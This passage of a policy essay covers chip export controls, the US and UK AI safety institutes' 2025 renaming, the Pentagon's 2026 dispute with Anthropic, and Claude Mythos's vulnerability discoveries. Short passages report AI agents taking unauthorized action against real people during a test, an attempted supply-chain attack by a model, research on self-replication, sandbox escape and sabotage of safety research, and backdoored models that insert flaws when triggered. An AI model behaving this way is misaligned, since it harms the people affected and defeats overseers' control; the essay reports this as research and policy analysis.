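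Supporters of selling chips to China reply that refusing to sell gives Huawei a protected market of Chinese customers, whose money and engineers will help it catch up. They would sell China chips a generation or more behind the best. Chinese developers would then keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, and Nvidia could spend the profits on research. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

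Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, and they disagree mainly about what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei lacks customers, American sales will slow it down, but if it lacks factory capacity, it will sell every chip it can make anyway, and American chips will add to China's total. Huawei's shortages of manufacturing capacity and advanced memory have so far supported the second view. Beijing's conduct has too, because a government that limits imports to protect its own chipmakers is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips. The case for sales is stronger in countries such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, where governments have no leading domestic chipmaker to protect and could choose either supplier.

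Supporters of non-proliferation, who frame AI as a weapon, also worry about holders of advanced AI other than China, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a version of their argument. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that exports carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. A thief gets the same model by copying its weights from a careless company in Munich as from one in Shanghai. An official who cares only about the lead over China has less reason to inspect the company in Munich, and an official who wants to promote exports has a reason not to inspect it.

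| | Deny and keep the lead | Sell and keep the world on American technology | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet company | Refuse | Sell older chips | Refuse |
| Malaysian data center | Sell if no chips or computing time reach China | Sell | Sell within limits, with strict security |
| German AI company | Sell | Sell | Sell, with conditions on security and resale |
| Weights of a frontier model | Keep from China | Encourage foreign customers to use the model | License each place that stores them |

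Non-proliferation requires the most from friendly governments, which may buy elsewhere if they find the terms insulting. It also works only while the dangerous models remain closed. BIS could not require a license for the weights of a Chinese model that anyone can download, and under its own exemption it would have stopped controlling American models that were no better than the Chinese one.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and the gap between models

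Smuggling weakened the controls but did not make them useless. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be a large supply for a Chinese laboratory but a small fraction of the millions of chips Nvidia sold that year. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, often legally, so the number of smuggled chips understates their access to American computing power.

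Estimates of Chinese chip output are nearly as uncertain. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts thought it could make several times as many, partly from stockpiled components. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. James says domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, but market share is a poor measure of total computing power when both governments are keeping the main foreign competitor out. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026), by Tao and Chi of the state-run *Global Times*, the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang concedes that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware, though many tasks in running them do not.

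Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

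The three-month American lead does not show whether four years of restrictions worked, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited access to chips. Opponents can argue that the lead is too small to justify the controls, while supporters can argue that China might be ahead without them. China also never faced a complete ban. It bought slower versions of the restricted chips until 2023 and H20s until 2025, and in 2026 its own government kept out H200s that Washington had approved. Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models, which takes far less computing power than making the same discoveries independently.

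A better test of the denial argument would compare how much computing power each country has for research and for serving customers, since a laboratory can match a rival's best model and still be unable to run it for as many people. The gap itself is more useful for assessing non-proliferation. If an open model takes six or seven months to match a closed one's ability to break into computers, guarding the closed model's weights gives defenders about that long to find and patch the flaws it could exploit.

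## The 2025 move from AI safety to security and dominance in the US and UK

In late 2023, a year after the first chip controls, American and British officials described advanced AI as a danger to every country, including China. By February 2025 both governments had largely stopped saying this in public. The work itself changed less, at least in Britain, which kept most of its research on AI risks and expanded it. The United States also kept testing models but eventually stopped publishing the results.

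### The warnings of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS later used for model weights. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report how they protected the weights and what testers found when they tried to make the model do harm. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The order also directed agencies to address discrimination, fraud and threats to privacy.

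Two days later, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), their joint statement, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control". Part of this danger would remain even if only one country had such models, so the declaration belongs largely to the hazard frame. It committed governments to little, mainly joint research, national policies that could differ, and another meeting.

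Both governments also announced safety institutes that week. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It planned to test whether models could help attackers, whether they harmed society (through biased answers, for example), whether their safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of them. Ministers wanted to stop developers from "marking their own homework", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. But the institute was not a regulator and would not certify models as safe. Growth was part of the case for the institute from the start, because ministers expected safer AI to spread faster through the economy.

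The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In late 2024 the US institute and its UK counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

### From January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duties. BIS had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The order required officials to undo measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim and to write an action plan within 180 days.

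On 11 February Vice President Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes as an example of the new official thinking. He also said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The speech therefore combined the asset and weapon frames and largely left out the hazard frame.

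About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vance had complained about too much regulation, while the British government thought the statement was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

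On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help ensure American "dominance of international AI standards".

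The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It treated AI mainly as a strategic asset, presenting it as a race that the United States had to win and calling for fewer rules, faster construction of data centers and exports of American AI systems to allies. But it also treated AI as a hazard, giving CAISI more testing to do, calling for research on how models work internally and how people can control them, and proposing stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

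### The British institute before and after

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its third progress report. By mid-2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

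AISI also published more. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and more than 70 from the twenty months after it. Much of the growth must come from the larger staff, and some of the posts only announce partnerships, but the subjects show that researchers kept testing models' abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded its research on loss of control, although its new name seemed to suggest less focus on the subject. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves onto other computers. AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though it had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. It has since studied whether AI agents can break out of closed test environments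 and whether they would sabotage safety research.

In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine test of hacking skills at AISI. AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

The main topic AISI dropped was bias. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department would deal with it. Bias had never been prominent in AISI's publications, since no title or summary on its blog from before the renaming mentions it. AISI therefore gave up a promise more than an established program. Other social research continued, including a study of how AI persuades people, which had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in *Science* (Beaumont,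 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists human influence and "societal resilience" alongside cyber misuse, crime and autonomous systems.

A new team works with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which in practice includes Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI reported that China's Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

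AISI has no power to block a release, and it had none under its old name. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which works directly for the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*. The 2023 mission was to protect humanity from surprise, but the new one covers at least as broad a range of risks.

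### The American institute before and after

Lutnick's statement kept CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, a role that Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum had given to its predecessor. But the statement narrowed the list of risks and did not mention loss of control, which the AI Action Plan partly restored seven weeks later.

Lutnick also gave CAISI two tasks that belong to the asset frame. The first was to compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign ones. The second was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory testing.

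The United States kept bias as a concern but redefined it. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The AI Action Plan proposed removing references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's guide to AI risks. It also proposed that officials check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda.

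Congress has never given CAISI much money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress noted that CAISI had received $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's work on AI. A loan from a government technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimated that even a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million a year to do its assigned work. By mid-2026, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

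CAISI kept publishing for a year after the renaming, and some of its best-known reports were on Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026 and found serious security flaws. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to White House officials, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), arguing that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out the next month on the British institute's website.

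Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. Paul Christiano, who had joined under Biden after leading alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. Yet in the safety documentation for their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the lack of credit suggests low visibility more than inactivity.

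CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). According to Transformer, the White House made the decision, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic. By November CAISI again had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

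| | UK, 2023–24 | UK, since February 2025 | US, 2023–24 | US, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Safety and security, including effects on society | Serious risks, mainly to security | Testing and guidance for AI safety | Testing for security risks, comparison with rivals, support for industry |
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024 | More than 100 | Small | Small |
| Budget | £100 million to start its predecessor | £66 million a year, with more promised | About $10 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 |
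| Published tests | Early model tests, two jointly with the US | Many, including Chinese models and loss of control | Two jointly with the UK | Several, including DeepSeek models, until June 2026 |
| Dropped | | Bias | | Fairness and "safety" as a label |
| Added | | Crime, more testing of foreign models | | Chinese models, opposition to foreign regulation |

The table leaves out the biggest American change in openness, which came a year after the renaming. By June 2026 officials were worried about models that could find software flaws, and a presidential order that month gave the National Security Agency a large role in classified testing. An official who thinks of a model as a weapon has good reason to keep its test results secret. CAISI could publish under the asset frame because reports that Chinese models were inferior helped American companies. It lost that freedom when the weapon frame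 became stronger.

### Why the two governments changed course

Domestic politics drove much of the shift in the United States. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Lutnick's complaint about censorship came from the same dispute, in which conservatives suspected that "safety" was an excuse for controlling what chatbots could say. In May 2025 the House passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed the ban.

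Rivalry with China gave the repeal a foreign-policy justification. On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI then warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Trump had promised to repeal the order before R1 came out, so China's success can explain the administration's urgency but not its original decision to repeal.

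British ministers mostly talked about growth. On the day of the renaming, they announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services, and argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), connected the institute to a plan for making Britain a center of AI innovation. The government still combines security with growth. In October 2026, it announced extra money for AISI as part of a package for AI companies and regional growth (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

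Relations with Washington probably mattered as well. Britain hoped to avoid American tariffs, and its institute depended on American companies for early access to their models. An institute that did not work on bias or free speech gave the new administration less to object to. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech, which supports this explanation, but no British official has confirmed it. If ministers were trying to please Washington, they still raised some safety concerns. The Munich press release had mentioned only misuse, but in his letter ten days later Kyle passed on a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might also come "from the models themselves". He said much the same in his statement to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

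### A change of priorities, of label or of standards

Some observers took the new names as evidence that the governments' priorities had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The best evidence for this view is the end of the reporting duties Biden had imposed, which nothing comparable replaced in 2025. Those duties were legal requirements, whereas the institutes' testing depended on companies' consent. CAISI's instructions to resist foreign regulation also had no equivalent under Biden.

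Others thought the name change protected the existing work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The British record since then mostly supports this view, because Britain's institute has more staff, money and published research on loss of control than it did before.

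In the United States, the new name may have saved the office. In early 2025, journalists reported that planned cuts at NIST could gut it. A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asked Congress to give CAISI more money and protect it from political turnover. Former Trump officials founded that think tank and would have found it harder to defend an office known for Biden's idea of safety. But the new name did not protect CAISI's director or its right to publish in 2026.

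*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes a more critical view, arguing that officials and companies use the language of security to lower the standards that AI has to meet. The paper is by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Its argument begins with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped create modern risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to set the limit. Starr suggested an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

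According to Khlaaf and West, nobody has set such a limit for AI, so AI companies and allied safety organizations have set their own. In established engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of borrowing such terms and weakening their meaning, then citing a race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military systems. They argue that this would weaken security, because an adversary could exploit the models' flaws. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), issued when Britain renamed the institute, objected on similar grounds to the institute's partnership with a defense laboratory.

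Hegseth's readiness to waive testing and certification in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy strongly supports part of this argument. The argument fits AISI less well, because it cannot approve military systems and much of its published work consists of finding faults in models and their safeguards. Khlaaf and West would also have objected to much of the AI safety work of 2023, which they see as speculative and too close to industry. Their complaint is therefore mainly about who sets the standards, so restoring the old names would not answer it.

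### Does racing without rules weaken national security?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments make themselves less secure when they drop safety rules to win a race. He rejects three assumptions behind the policy, including that a lead will last and that rules slow innovation. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads are short. He argues that clear rules can attract investment and give companies a target, and points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry.

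The third assumption is that a faster race makes a country safer on balance. Abiri expects it to make countries less safe, with the harm growing over time. Weak rules would first help adversaries spread disinformation and attack computer networks, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally push governments to deploy systems that nobody can control. Each country's attempt to get ahead would leave all of them more vulnerable.

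Defenders of the American policy can reply that it left rules in place. Export controls and ordinary criminal and liability law still applied, and the AI Action Plan recommended more testing. Biden's order had mostly required companies to report what they were doing and had not limited how capable a model could be, so its repeal lifted no cap on capability. The government did lose information that helps it spot danger early.

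They can also argue that a short lead matters, because even a few months gives American agencies time to patch the flaws a new model finds. Much of the research Abiri cites on innovation concerns environmental regulation. Engineers can design to a numerical emissions limit, but regulators have no equally good measure of whether an AI system will obey its operators.

Their best reply is that if the United States slows down alone, China may catch up, and Americans will face the same dangers from someone else's models. Abiri cites the rapid spread of AI as a reason to doubt that any lead will last. That spread also limits what American rules can achieve once foreign open-weight models catch up.

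This reply is strongest for dangers that come from other people. It is a much weaker excuse for poor precautions against accidents with a country's own systems, because better containment of a model in California reduces the risk there whatever China does. The agents that acted against real people during AISI's 2026 test were run in a friendly government's laboratory by people whose job was to study such dangers.

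## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a disagreement over precautions for American AI systems became a contract dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating the company a risk to national security.

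### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

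In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made standard for AI contracts in his January strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

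On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them. Then he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

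Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran, in which the military used Claude for targeting, began the following day.

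OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department had agreed to principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. He said existing law and policy already reflected those principles. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If Altman described the deal accurately, the companies differed less over the two uses than over who could change the limits. The government can rewrite its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

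### Elected government against the supplier's judgment

The Pentagon mainly argued that voters elect the president and Congress to make the laws and direct the armed forces, so a company that forbids a lawful use is making military policy without having been elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a supplier with such a veto might next object to a particular war.

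There was also a practical argument that an officer defending a ship against a drone swarm has seconds to act and can't ask a lawyer whether the defense counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If several suppliers each set their own terms, commanders would also have to remember which model they could use for what. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" by keeping control over lawful uses of technology a mission depends on.

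Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On weapons, Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He presented this as a manufacturer's knowledge of its product, not as doubt about the department's competence.

Amodei argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could once use such records to follow only a few people, but a model could use them to profile everyone who attended a protest, and each step might be legal. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

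Both sides saw AI as a strategic asset. Amodei began his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by affirming "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States". Hegseth also treated AI as an asset when he demanded unrestricted access, and as a weapon that the state must control when he objected to a company having a veto. Anthropic treated AI as a hazard in its argument about reliability, because a system that picks the wrong target is dangerous whichever army uses it. In its argument about surveillance, the company treated AI as a weapon that its own government might misuse. Both dangers would remain even if only the United States had AI.

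The democratic argument is strongest against a company that wants to settle a question of public policy permanently. It is weaker where no law covers the use or the executive can change the rules, since "any lawful use" then means roughly any use that the department's lawyers approve. Anthropic's reliability argument justifies a restriction only until the models pass a suitable test, which need not be the company's own assessment of them.

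### Could Claude be both indispensable and a risk?

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other labeled Claude essential to national security. The department's later conduct was also hard to reconcile with the security-risk designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

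Yet a product can be risky because its buyer can't do without it. For years the United States launched military satellites on rockets with Russian-made engines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress ordered the Pentagon to phase the engines out, but launches continued while American companies built a replacement. On this reading, Hegseth believed that the military was becoming dependent on a supplier that might withhold its product in a crisis. He could remove the supplier's conditions by law or replace the supplier, which would take time. The six-month phase-out fits this reading well.

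The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic does not fit a concern about military dependence, since a missile maker that uses Claude to write advertisements doesn't make the military more dependent on Claude. The threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if the Pentagon was worried about the contract. If it feared sabotage, forcing an unwilling company to keep supplying the software would have been reckless.

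The department said it feared sabotage. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle, leaving the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But by the time of Lin's ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the department installed it. The government relied instead on the fear that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a model before delivery.

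Such tampering is possible in principle. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The department tests new models before using them, but tests can miss behavior that appears only under special conditions. But any AI company could tamper with its models this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted, and it offered little evidence of bad faith. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

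### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, identifies them as sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 covers the military's own sensitive systems and concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. Section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, is broader and refers to "any person" and to manipulation as well as sabotage.

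On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond, and misapplied section 3252. She noted that Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The department was still free to buy AI from another company.

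The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on the section 4713 designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, reasoning that a company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges from managing military AI purchases during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

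At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was "unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If a model is unpredictable, a buyer should test it and limit its use, but replacing Claude with another company's unpredictable model does not solve the problem.

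The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The judges also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs when it says it no longer trusts a supplier. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts,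 the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

### If Claude were a weapon, an ordinary supply or a hazard

The dispute might have ended quietly if officials had treated Claude as an ordinary supply. Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to accept the usual licence for commercial software unless it conflicts with the law or the agency's needs, and a buyer that dislikes the terms goes elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department turned to a rarely used law instead of these ordinary channels. But ordinary purchasing depends on a competitive market, and for some tasks the department may find only one model good enough.

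If Claude were legally a weapon, Anthropic would have little claim to decide how it is used, since the maker of a bomb has no say over targets. But Claude would then need the same legal review and testing as other new weapons. Arms makers also tell their customers what a product can safely do, such as how fast an aircraft can fly before its wings fail, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare resembles such a warning. The classification would seriously harm Anthropic's business, because munitions generally need a State Department licence for each export and Anthropic sells Claude around the world.

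If AI were treated as a hazardous technology, neither the seller nor the user would have the final say on safety. The Pentagon already handles explosives this way. A safety board sets the minimum distance between ammunition stores and homes, and a commander who wants to store ammunition closer needs formal approval. A similar board for AI could decide how reliably a model must identify targets, and its rules would apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alike. Hegseth did the opposite in January, creating a board to waive requirements.

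The argument about surveillance is over what a model's operators should be allowed to do with it. Neither testing nor a safety board would resolve this, because a model that correctly compiles a file on every protester is working as its operators intended.

### Who should set the rules?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, thinks the military should have the main role in setting rules for AI warfare. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he argues that armed forces need rules so that their weapons work as intended. After the Patriot's second deadly friendly-fire accident in 2003, for example, the American military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also argues that bureaucracy and slow purchasing delay AI far more than ethics does.

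Many former officials took Anthropic's side in court. The D.C. Circuit lists supporting briefs from former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, among others, and only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. A former official can believe that the Pentagon, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses Claude and still object to the Pentagon punishing a supplier that refuses. Technology companies also worry about the precedent. CCIA, an industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

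A supplier may still refuse to sell for a particular use, and neither court held otherwise. How far the government may go in response remains in dispute. The Pentagon's democratic argument supports letting Congress decide on the two uses at least as much as it supports leaving them to the secretary of war. Congress could permit or forbid them by statute, whichever model the military used. Anthropic's limits would have applied only to Claude, and the department could have used another company's model for the same work.

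## US policy on frontier models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after a judge blocked the Pentagon's first measures against Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not yet sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. President Trump had returned to office promising American dominance in AI and fewer rules for the companies that build it. His officials now had to decide what to do about models that could break into banks, hospitals and government networks.

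### Claude Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many firewalls run on. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

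Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was admitting about 150 more organizations. In October it moved them into a program where security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

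Restricting who may use a model treats it as a weapon. Anthropic also described AI as a strategic asset, writing that America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Yet the software repairs helped everyone, since a Linux patch protects servers in Shanghai as well as Ohio. The restriction could only allow time for those repairs. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimated, the head start that began in April would have ended by about November.

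### The cancelled order

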